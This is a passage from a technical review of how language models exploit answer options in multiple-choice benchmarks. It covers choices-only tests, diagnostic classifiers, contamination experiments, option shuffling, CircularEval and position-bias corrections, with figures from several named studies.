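A choices-only test would miss this cue because the four options look equally good without the stem. A researcher therefore has to check grammar separately, with the stem in place. BenchMarker includes this check when it uses language models to judge each question against 19 rules for writing multiple-choice items. Balepur and colleagues found that every HellaSwag question broke more than one rule. But across the 12 benchmarks they audited, writing errors tended to lower models' accuracy, so most of the errors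 probably confused models more than they helped them. This result covers all the rules together, so it does not show how often grammar gives away an answer.

### A diagnostic routine

Namjoo and colleagues' audit of TruthfulQA can serve as a routine for other benchmarks. The researcher first computes a few simple features of every option. Theirs were:

- whether the option opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
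- how often it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

The next step is to fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Each feature is first rescaled to z, its distance from the benchmark's average in standard deviations. An option's score, apart from a constant, is then

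s = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₆z₆,

where a positive weight β means that options with more of that feature tend to be correct. The classifier should train on one part of the benchmark and predict the rest, with all the options for a question kept in the same part. Otherwise it could learn from one option of a question and be tested on another.

Accuracy can mislead when the classifier labels options one at a time. With four options per question, a classifier that calls every option wrong is 75% accurate. Namjoo and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct option gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.715 on the revised TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering part.

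The weights suggest which cue matters, but a cue's weight can be spread across related features. Dropping the feature for an opening negation barely changed the results on TruthfulQA, because the count of negations carries much of the same information. Dropping both features lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.592. Researchers should therefore remove related features together before concluding that a cue is unimportant.

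The last step is to read the questions that the classifier gets right. The difference between two options' scores is the sum of each feature's weight times the difference in that feature, so the largest term shows which cue decided the question. Suppose negation has a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2. If the correct option is 1.5 standard deviations higher than the wrong one on negation and 0.5 lower on length, negation adds 1.2 to its advantage and length subtracts 0.1, leaving 1.1. Reading these questions can also show whether a feature reflects a legitimate reason to choose the option, as "no" sometimes does in TruthfulQA.

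Six features cannot cover every cue. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) trained logistic regressions on the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each prompt, and these predicted the correct answers on several benchmarks. With this method, a researcher doesn't have to guess the cue in advance. But there are many more weights to interpret, and with few questions a classifier may pick up words that match the correct answers only by chance.

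A low AUC therefore rules out only the features in the audit. PIQA had an AUC of 0.509, close to chance, yet nearly all of Raman and colleagues' reasoning models did well when shown only its options. The models probably recognised which of the two options would work in practice, which counts of words or negations can't measure. MedHallu, a medical hallucination benchmark, had an AUC of 0.821 with all six features and 0.710 with word count alone, so evening out the lengths of its options would leave other cues in place.

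If the routine finds a cue, the researcher can confirm it by changing it and testing again, as Zhao's team did with length and Namjoo's did with negation. A model's written reasoning may suggest more cues to test. The researcher also needs to count how often the correct answer appears in each position, because none of these features records an option's place in the list.

### What option probabilities add

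A model's probabilities for the options contain more information than its final choice. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used them to measure how evenly the options that a model rejects compete with one another. They set aside the option with the highest probability, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂(k − 1),

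where k is the number of options. H is 1 when the rejected options are equally likely and close to 0 when one of them takes nearly all the remaining probability. If a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, H is 1. If it gives them 70%, 28%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.27, and two of the options are hardly competing at all. Accuracy would be the same in both cases.

A low value might point to distractors that nobody would choose, but it doesn't show why. It is also unreliable for individual questions. Song and Park compared three small models and found almost no correlation between their values for the same questions, so they use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

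To find questions worth checking, the researchers replaced the distractors with the names of unrelated cities. The correct answer should then be obvious, and accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on four benchmarks. They reviewed 30 questions that models still got wrong. In 21 cases the replacement caused the error, for example because the question asked which option was *not* something, so any city was a correct answer. The other nine had possible faults, including wrong answer keys and, in one case, fractions that a file conversion had turned into dates.

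This method is better at finding flawed questions than at finding shortcuts, though it still misses most of the flawed questions. Of 373 MMLU questions that experts had also reviewed, nine were flawed. The city-name test flagged two of these nine and no others. Adding a language model that looked for unclear questions and options raised the number of flaws found to four, but also produced seven false alarms. A simpler test from the same study reveals more about shortcuts. When Song and Park masked every word of the question, average accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 83.4% to 26.7%, close to chance. On HellaSwag it fell only from 73.3% to 58.0%.

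## Deciding whether choices-only success is a fault

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have used a shallow cue, worked out the missing question and answered it, or remembered the item from its training data. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is flawed. A repair that helps in one of these cases can be useless or harmful in another.

If the model used a shallow cue, such as the soda can being the only drink, the question is flawed. Its author can rewrite the options, shuffle them if the cue is only in their order, or drop the question.

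If the model inferred the question from the options, it probably used some of the knowledge that the item should test. Deleting every such item would throw away sound questions, especially on standard topics, where the question is easiest to guess. Preventing the inference is also difficult, because the item writer would need options that each answer an equally likely question. Whether the inference counts as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A model that reconstructs the question on a science test still has to know the facts, but on a reading test it can do so without reading the passage.

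If the model remembered the item, the wording may be fine, and the item may still work for models that have never seen it. Rewording the item might help for a while, but writing new questions is more reliable.

### Inferring the missing question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fitted the four options and then answer it. They read 50 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2 70B chose the correct option this way. In 43 of these, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the real one. In another 50 cases where the model chose a wrong option, the invented question never matched the real one.

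The researchers had a person with web access correctly answer questions that were plausible but different from the real ones. Those answers would have scored 29.3% on the real items, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that inferring the question explains some of the models' choices-only success but not all of it.

Reasoning models make these inferences easier to study because they write them down. In their 2025 study of 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, Balepur and colleagues found that every model did well above chance from the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. One of the researchers then read 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B on ARC. The traces contained five strategies:

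- recalling a fact that makes an option true
- eliminating options that are false, such as one that has spiders eating grass
- noticing a pattern among the options
- guessing the missing question
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed 93% of the time. The researchers think only the shallow cues bypass the skills that a multiple-choice question should test.

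One trace shows how a model can infer a missing question from its options, which here were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model reasoned that the question could be about the only renewable resource, trees, or the only metal, aluminum. It chose trees on the grounds that schools ask about renewable resources more often. Narrowing the options to two required some science, but choosing between them relied on knowledge of what exams tend to ask.

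When a trace included a guess at the missing question, the researchers compared the guess with the real one. The guess had the same meaning as the real question in 83% of the traces that ended in a correct answer on ARC, and in 77% on MMLU. For traces that ended in a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%.

This gap is less impressive than it looks. A question that a model writes to fit a wrong option will rarely mean the same as the real one, because the two have different answers. A model might also choose an option first, for whatever reason, and then write a question to fit it. The high match rate shows that the models can tell what kind of question goes with a set of options, but not that they arrived at their answers this way.

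The researchers also tested which strategies were associated with correct answers. On ARC, responses whose traces contained a shallow cue had roughly half the odds of being correct, after controlling for the model and the other strategies. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure. Judging by their traces, then, the models did not get most of their correct answers from shallow cues.

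The models' reasoning traces passed three checks of whether they can be trusted. When reasoning, the models mostly kept the answers they had given without it. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. When the researchers altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or inserting "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks make it less likely that the traces leave out something obvious, but a trace can be consistent with an answer without describing what caused it.

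Editing the options gives stronger evidence, as it did in the item about exothermic reactions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked the car engine because it didn't belong in a kitchen. That example also shows how closely a shallow cue can resemble a legitimate pattern. The model sorted the options into categories, just as it would to separate trees from oil and coal. But the question about trees was about renewability, while kitchens have nothing to do with exothermic reactions. An auditor can only see this by comparing the model's reasoning with the real question.

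The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions before, although none of the guesses matched the original word for word.

### Remembering the item

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute choices-only success mainly to contamination. They gave 17 open models only the options from six benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse inputs without a question. Shuffling the options made little difference to accuracy, so position bias could not explain the models' success.

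Cao and colleagues next kept each correct answer but replaced its distractors with random wrong options from the same subject. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU, and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They suspected that the model had memorised particular combinations of options. But new distractors would also disrupt any comparison between the options and remove hints about the missing question, so the drop fits all three explanations.

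Their main experiment tested contamination more directly. They took 30 subjects from MMLU and 30 from CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart. They trained a model on the test questions from 15 subjects in each set and left the other 15 out of training. They then measured the model's accuracy when it saw only the answer options.

| Benchmark and model | Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
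| CMMLU, LLaMA-3 8B | Trained | 33.3% | 62.9% |
| CMMLU, LLaMA-3 8B | Untouched | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2 7B | Trained | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2 7B | Untouched | 27.7% | 36.5% |

Accuracy rose by 29.6 percentage points on the CMMLU subjects used in training and by 2.4 on the others. If the training had taught the models only general cues, the two gains should have been about equal, so most of the gain on the trained subjects probably came from having seen those particular questions.

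The result on MMLU is harder to interpret. LLaMA-2 7B gained 8.8 points on subjects it had not trained on, and it can't have done so by memorizing those questions. It may have learned cues that the subjects share, or just become better at the format. Other cues may be specific to one subject, and these would have raised accuracy only on the subjects it trained on. Holding out some questions from each of those subjects would have separated the effect of such cues from that of memorization.

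The experiment shows that contamination can produce high choices-only accuracy, but not how much it contributes to that accuracy in models that companies have released. Cao and colleagues trained their models intensively on benchmark questions just before the test, whereas a released model's training data may have included the same questions only a few times among a vast amount of other text.

Balepur and colleagues, by contrast, tested released models for memorisation in *Artifacts or Abduction*, but they checked only for stored answer letters and found almost no sign of them. Shuffling the options barely affected Cao's models, so if memory explains their success, they must have memorised the wording rather than the letters. The two results are therefore compatible.

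Comparing benchmarks suggests that choices-only success doesn't require contamination. In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found almost none of HellaSwag's questions and only 5% of PIQA's on web pages. Yet three strong models solved 84% of HellaSwag's questions and 88% of PIQA's from the options alone. This evidence is limited because BenchMarker's web search missed many copies that human annotators found, and developers may train on dataset files that a search doesn't return.

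Cao and colleagues also propose using choices-only success to detect which questions a model has trained on. In their test, all the contaminated questions came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU, so a model that had only learned HellaSwag's style would have looked contaminated too. If a model can answer a question from its options alone, an auditor should therefore look for other evidence, such as copies of the question online, before concluding that the model has seen it.

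### When models can also see the question

In normal use, a model sees the question as well as the options, so it may not need a shortcut. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with a contrast set of 820 questions in pairs. The two questions in a pair have the same two options but different correct answers. In one pair, the options are the sun and the rain, and each is correct for one question.

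A model that ignores the question cannot beat chance on such a pair. If it picks the sun with probability p, it is right with probability p on one question and 1 − p on the other. Its average accuracy is

(p + (1 − p))/2 = 50%,

whatever cue determines p.

Balepur and Rudinger built these questions from existing ones, because new questions might have differed in style or difficulty. They started with 7,611 questions from six commonsense datasets, including ARC and PIQA. They linked two questions if the correct answer to each had nearly the same meaning as a distractor in the other, so both answers had already served as plausible wrong options. An algorithm then found the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the resulting questions with randomly paired ones, and all three found the distractors in the linked questions more plausible.

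The researchers ranked 12 open models on the original questions and on the contrast set, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. τ was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, so only about four of the 66 pairs switched in the first case and three in the second. A model that owed its high rank to the options should have fallen in the contrast-set ranking, but none fell much.

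Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the 12 models was a "choices-only cheater". But this finding is about rankings, which would have stayed the same if all the models had relied on the options to a similar degree. Cutting each question to two options also removes cues that depend on comparing several, such as an odd one out. A model that does well on the contrast set can evidently use the question when it has to, but it might still have used a cue on the original version.

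The result may not hold for today's reasoning models, because all 12 models tested predate them and newer models are often better at answering from the options alone. The best evidence on newer models comes from the trace study, in which Balepur and colleagues also read what the three models wrote when given the question. Shallow cues still appeared, but usually after the model had solved the problem. On a question about a turtle's speed, for instance, the model wrote that some options were too fast to be plausible. This suggests that the models used such cues mainly to check their answers, although the doubts about trusting traces apply here too. Running current reasoning models on the contrast set would be a more direct test.

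### BenchMarker's rule

BenchMarker applies the distinction between shallow cues and inference to individual questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are given only the options, choose an answer, and then guess what the question was. Another model compares each guess with the real question. The tool flags a question as having a shortcut if, by majority vote, the three models choose the correct answer but their guesses do not match the question.

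Balepur and colleagues applied this rule to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The table shows eight of them.

| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Flagged as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22% | 20% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% |

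On TruthfulQA, the rule cuts the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%, because the models could usually guess the question from the answer options. The researchers conclude that choices-only accuracy by itself greatly overstates how common shortcuts are.

The rule can make errors in both directions. For example, it can flag a question that the model answered correctly by luck. AQuA has five options per question, so random guessing is right 20% of the time, and a model that guesses is unlikely to state the real question. Many of the flags in AQuA may therefore come from lucky guesses.

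The test can also miss real shortcuts. The models choose an answer before they guess the question, so a model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, then guess a question about recycling to fit it, and the item would pass. The instructions for comparing questions are also lenient, since a guess counts as a match if someone who knew its answer could probably answer the real question too. When the researchers checked the comparisons against 271 human labels, GPT-5 agreed with 82% of them, compared with 64% if every item had been labelled sound. But the annotators only judged whether the two questions matched, so their labels don't show whether the model used a shortcut.

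A more basic problem is that an item can contain a shallow cue and also allow a model to infer the question. This is probably true of many TruthfulQA items. Turner's odd-one-out rule scored 73% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The BenchMarker audit cites the original TruthfulQA, and if it used that version, many of the questions it passed must also have contained such a cue. The 6% figure is better read as the share of questions that strong models solved without being able to guess what the question was. A weaker model, or one trained on similar questions, might still use the cues in the rest. An auditor should therefore also check items that pass the audit for simple cues such as length and negation.

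The team also tested whether the flagged questions affected comparisons between models. They ran ten models on the full questions from all 12 benchmarks, then removed the flagged ones. No model changed rank, and no model's accuracy changed by more than half a percentage point. However, removing the same number of questions at random also left the ranking unchanged. The models' accuracies ranged from 53% to 88%, so only a large effect could have reordered most of them.

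When given the full questions, the models correctly answered 84.5% of those that could be solved from the options alone and 69.0% of the rest. But they scored about 77% on both flagged and unflagged questions. If shortcuts were inflating scores, they should have scored higher on the flagged questions. The gap between 84.5% and 69.0% may mean that some questions are easy with or without the stem. It is also possible that shortcuts did help on the flagged questions, but that these were harder to begin with.

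### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak and colleagues argue that the format itself is the problem, because choosing among options is a different task from producing an answer. A model that answers freely has to produce any correct answer, whereas a multiple-choice question supplies one and the model only has to distinguish it from several wrong answers. On this view, even a legitimate inference from the options is a problem, because people who ask a language model a question rarely supply a list of answers that includes the right one.

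They tested how much this matters on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose free-form answers a program can check. They ran Qwen2.5-7B with and without options and measured how well the two results agreed on each question, using Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. π was only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. When a small language model graded the free-form answers by comparing them with the reference answer, its grades agreed with the program's with a π of 0.97.

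Some of these disagreements are lucky guesses and don't come from cues in the options. Options also help a model that is solving the problem properly, because it can try again if its result is not on the list, and Chandak and colleagues observed models doing this. The distinction doesn't matter much for their argument, since a model answering without options would have none of this help. It does matter to someone repairing a benchmark, because better distractors can remove a cue but can't stop a model from checking its result against the list.

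Models also changed places in the rankings when they had to write their own answers. On MMLU-Pro questions that had a single clear answer without the options, open models such as R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the rankings, while several OpenAI models rose. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model scored 60%.

This is compatible with the stable rankings on Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set because the two studies test different things. The contrast set is still multiple-choice, so it tests whether a model uses the question when choosing. Chandak and colleagues test whether a model that chooses well can also produce the answer. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Chandak and colleagues also accept that a model given the question may not use shortcuts in the options.

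The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a benchmark score should mean. If it should show that a model can recognise a correct answer, a designer can keep the format and repair the items whose options contain shallow cues. Testing whether a model can answer unaided requires removing the options, but many existing questions don't work without them. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough to answer freely and had a single correct answer, they lost more than half of their data, and the remaining questions were skewed toward science and mathematics.

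## Shuffling the options

Shuffling the options is the easiest fix that keeps the multiple-choice format. It doesn't change the wording of the questions, and a short program can apply it to a whole benchmark. It stops the position of the correct answer from being a clue, but it cannot remove clues in the wording.

### Ways to shuffle and score

The simplest method draws one random order for each question and gives every model the same shuffled benchmark. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) did this with questions from the US law school admission test. One shuffle balances the positions of the correct answers only approximately. With 1,000 four-option questions, the number of correct answers at C will usually be between 223 and 277, rather than exactly 250. A model that always answers C would therefore usually score between 22.3% and 27.7%. If the shuffled benchmark stays fixed and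 public, later models can also memorise the new order.

Averaging over several random orders reduces the effect of luck. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that process video and sound, ran each six-option question with the options in three random orders. The team used a formula to compute the orders from each question's details, so other researchers can reproduce them, and checked that each position held the correct answer about 16.7% of the time.

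Rotation puts each option in each position exactly once. A four-option question appears in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which takes four runs, while testing every possible order would take 24. With ten options, rotation takes 10 runs and testing every order would take 3,628,800. However, rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so it cannot reveal every effect of their arrangement.

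The researcher then has to combine the results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of its four rotations. Averaging gives it 0.75 points, and a majority vote gives it a full point. CircularEval, a stricter rule, gives it no points because a model must be right in every rotation to earn credit. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to language models.

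The average estimates how well the model does when it sees a question once, with the options in a random order. The vote measures a system that asks the model several times and often does better. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* reports that two corrections, one of them a vote over ten random orders, raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. In *Hearing the Order* (2025), which tested models that listen to audio, a vote over all possible orders improved results more than a vote over rotations did.

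CircularEval has a very low chance level. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 1/4 chance of being right in each of four rotations, so it gets credit with probability

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%.

CircularEval gives almost no credit for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to 46.7% of the questions and guesses the rest, its ordinary accuracy is 60%, but its CircularEval score is 46.9%.

The figure of 1/256 holds only if the four guesses are independent. A model that always answers A scores 0, because the correct answer is at A in only one rotation. A model without relevant knowledge can score 25% if it picks the same option in every rotation, wherever that option appears. CircularEval therefore rewards consistency as well as knowledge, and a model may be consistent because it follows a shortcut.

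### Correcting for position bias

Researchers can also leave the options where they are and adjust the model's answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues that treats the probability a model gives each letter as the product of two things, its preference for the letter and its judgement of the option's content. Dividing out the first leaves the second:

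P(content in position i) ∝ P(observed for letter i) / P(preference for letter i).

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so it answers A. Suppose also that its preferences for the letters alone are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. Dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 25%, 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%, so the corrected answer is B.

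To estimate a model's preferences for particular letters, the researcher runs a small sample of questions in several orders. A full set of rotations puts every option in every position, so differences in content cancel out and the preference for letters remains. The other questions then need only one run each. The method requires the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide in full. It also assumes that the preference is similar across questions.

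Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, tried to correct the model itself. They set about 0.002% of its weights to zero, and they also added "I don't know" to the options. If the model ranked "I don't know" first, they took its next choice. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on ARC from 52.3% to 65.3%.

Part of this gain may come from how the researchers read the model's answers. They calculated the 52.3% from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. When they treated the same model as a closed system, without access to its probabilities or weights, it scored 65.7% with no correction.

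Choi and colleagues also found that models chose letters more unevenly on questions they got wrong. A fixed preference for certain letters would produce this pattern, since it can change the answer only when the model doesn't strongly favor one option based on content. Correcting for the preference makes scores more accurate, but it doesn't change the benchmark or remove any cues in its wording.

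### Options that refer to other options

Some options stop making sense when they move. "None of the above" has nothing above it at the top of a list, and "both A and B" may refer to different answers after a shuffle. Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *LegalBench.PT*, which introduces a benchmark of Portuguese law. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn 341 university exams, most of them open-ended, into short questions that a program could grade, and had 4,723 questions left after filtering.

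Shuffling was necessary because GPT-4o had a strong tendency to put the correct answer second. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that many other models also spread correct answers unevenly across positions when writing questions, and that most favoured A in mathematics. Larger models were not reliably less biased, although reasoning models were somewhat better. Anyone who builds a benchmark with a language model should therefore expect to have to shuffle the options.

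Canaverde and colleagues found 18 questions with options that referred to others, and applied two rules:

- If an option mentioned another by its letter, as in "both options a) and b) are possible", they left the whole question in its original order.
- If an option said "none of the above" or "all of the above", they kept it last and shuffled only the options before it.

They shuffled everything else. The exceptions are so few among thousands of questions that any remaining skew is negligible. In a benchmark with more exceptions, it might be better to replace letters that refer to other options with the text of those options, so that every option can be shuffled.

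Keeping "all of the above" last ensures that it still makes sense after shuffling, but it can leave a cue to the correct answer. In a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 78 with options of this kind. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, 37 times in position D. If all 41 are among the 78, a test-taker who always chose that option would get about 53% of the 78 right, roughly twice the chance level. Moving the option elsewhere would not remove the cue, because the test-taker could still recognise its wording.

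Questions answered by "all of the above" and similar options can also distort measurements of position bias. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini rate each option separately, so that order could not affect the result. The model scored 77.4% on questions with the correct answer at D, and 82.6% when these questions were removed. Its score at D had been lower partly because some of the questions there were harder for this method. Comparing the same questions across rotations of the options avoids the problem.

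### Why shuffling cannot remove a cue in the text

Shuffling the k options of each question can make the correct answer equally likely to land in any position. A rule that chooses by position alone then has an expected accuracy of 1/k, or 25% with four options.

The result applies to any rule that picks an answer by its position, even if that position changes from question to question. Such rules include favouring C, recalling a memorised answer letter for each question, and following a repeating pattern in the answer key. Shuffling brings the accuracy of all of them to chance, on average with random orders and exactly with a full set of rotations.

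The rule "pick the longest option" selects the same option in every order, because shuffling does not change the options' lengths. If the longest option is correct in 450 of 1,000 questions, the rule scores 45% both before and after shuffling. Shuffling also does not change the score from picking the only drink in a list, the option with a negation, or an answer whose words the model remembers.

CircularEval doesn't detect such a rule either. A model that always picks the longest option picks it in all four rotations, so its score stays at 45%. That score might look like strong evidence of knowledge, since the chance level is 0.4%.

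Some rules use both the text of the options and their order. A model might pick the longest option but choose the first one when two are equally long, or it might recognise a set of options only in the order it first saw them. Shuffling makes these rules less accurate but may not reduce them to chance. A fall in choices-only accuracy after shuffling therefore shows that order mattered, while an unchanged score suggests that the model was using the text.

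### Shuffling compared with exchanging distractors

Shuffling barely changed the choices-only accuracy of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. On ARC, the average fell from 38.37% to 38.19%. Chance is 25%, so shuffling removed about 1% of the models' advantage over guessing.

None of the six benchmarks showed a statistically significant change, but the test could have missed a small, consistent one. It compared the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated groups of models, and the models differed widely from one another. The size of the change on ARC is more informative than these test results.

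Replacing the distractors with wrong options from other questions had a much larger effect. Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU, which removed 57% of its advantage over guessing, and from 43.9% to 30.7% on CMMLU, which removed 70%. Much of the advantage must therefore have depended on the particular set of options.

The rest of the advantage remained even though the new distractors were unrelated to the question. It probably came from the correct answer itself, which might be recognisably true, familiar from training, or different in style from wrong options in general. Neither shuffling nor exchanging distractors changes the correct answer, so neither can remove such cues.

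### The medical stress tests

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, made a similar comparison with medical questions. They selected 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying image, and removed the image. The models still received the stem, so this was not a choices-only test, but the stem was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so chance accuracy was 20%.

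The researchers first reordered the options. In a separate test, they replaced one to four of the wrong options with options from other questions. The table shows four of the models they tested.

| Model | Image | Original | Reordered | All four distractors replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Removed | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Removed | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Removed | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
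| OpenAI o4-mini | Removed | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | Shown | 66.3% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 67.4% | 70.3% | 92.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | Shown | 61.7% | 64.0% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Shown | 58.9% | 55.4% | 85.1% |

A fifth model, GPT-4o, usually refused to answer without the image and scored 3.4%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy after reordering as evidence that models rely on the position or arrangement of the options. GPT-5 lost 5.7 percentage points, or ten of the 175 questions. That is much larger than the 0.18-point change in Cao's average on ARC, but with so few questions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 37.7% extends about 7.2 points either way. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the interval for their difference would extend about 10 points either way and include zero.

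The two scores come from the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise. What matters then is how many answers changed. Let b be the number of questions that GPT-5 got right only in the original order, and c the number it got right only after reordering. A standard test for paired results, McNemar's test, treats the difference as significant at the 5% level when

(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

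Here b − c is 10, but the accuracies alone don't show how many questions GPT-5 lost and how many it gained. If it lost 15 and gained 5, the result is 100/20 = 5, which is significant. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the result is 100/50 = 2, which is not.

With the image shown, GPT-5 gained 4.6 points, or eight questions, after the options were reordered. Gu and colleagues say this gain may be random variation, and the same could be true of a loss of ten questions. Without the image, three of the four models in the table lost accuracy after reordering, which is some evidence of a real effect, but o4-mini's accuracy did not change. These results are consistent with either a moderate effect of option order or almost none.

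Replacing all four distractors had a much clearer effect, lowering GPT-5's score from 66 correct answers to 35, exactly the number expected from guessing. The drop is significant under McNemar's test for every possible count of questions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Accuracy also fell as the researchers replaced more distractors, from 33.1% with one replaced to 29.2% with two and 24.3% with three.

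The models' success without the image therefore depended on which options appeared together. If the stem had pointed to the diagnosis, replacing the other options with unrelated ones should have made the diagnosis easier to pick out. If the wording of the correct answers had been enough to identify them, some advantage should have remained, as it did for Qwen2-72B on MMLU. The models may have memorised the original sets of options, or they may have used relations between the options, such as one diagnosis resembling all the others.

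With the image shown, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see a skin condition can rule out four unrelated diagnoses without knowing which condition it is. Random replacement removed the shortcut but also most of the difficulty, so the designer would need new distractors that fit the question.

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which they attribute to a strategy of elimination. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the rise. GPT-5's original score corresponds to a normalised score of 0.22 with five options. If it ruled out "Unknown" and had the same normalised score on the other four, its accuracy would be

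0.22 + 0.78/4 ≈ 0.42.

The researchers describe the improvement as consistent across models, but o3 fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

### Order sensitivity in older models

Shuffling is more useful against models that answer differently when the options move. Early studies found this was common. Megagon Labs found gaps of up to 75 percentage points between the lowest and highest accuracy that reordering could produce. GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1 points on a benchmark where its accuracy was above 90%. The researchers concluded that models were most sensitive to order when they were unsure which of their top choices was correct, and that position bias then influenced which one they picked.

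Zong and colleagues gave models credit for a question only if they answered it correctly in every possible order of the options. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B on MMLU fell from 52.2% to 18.3%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 64.8% to 40.4%. On BoolQ, which has two options per question, Llama 2 7B fell from 61.8% to 8.2%, so it must usually have picked the same position in both orders. Falcon-7B scored 70.9% on MMLU when the correct answer was always at A and 3.7% when it was always at B.

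These figures describe the worst case, so they greatly exaggerate how much a score changes after one random shuffle. Zong and colleagues also compared their results with the ordinary chance level of 25%, although a model that guessed independently on each of the 24 orders would almost never get all of them right.

They also argued that position bias could not explain the whole drop, because accuracy was lower over all orders than when the correct answer stayed in any one position. Models may respond to the arrangement of the distractors, but requiring them to be right in more orders would lower the score even if they didn't. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each order, it would be right in all four rotations 81% of the time and in all 24 orders 29% of the time.

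### Order sensitivity in models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still change many individual answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng tested four models on every rotation of the options in 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 ARC questions, and counted the questions on which a model did not always choose the same option.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU answers that changed | ARC accuracy | ARC answers that changed |
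|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

These changes can largely cancel out in overall accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the MMLU questions, but its accuracy barely depended on where the correct answer was, with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points across the four positions. Reasoning before answering removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's overall preference for certain positions, reducing the standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of the questions.

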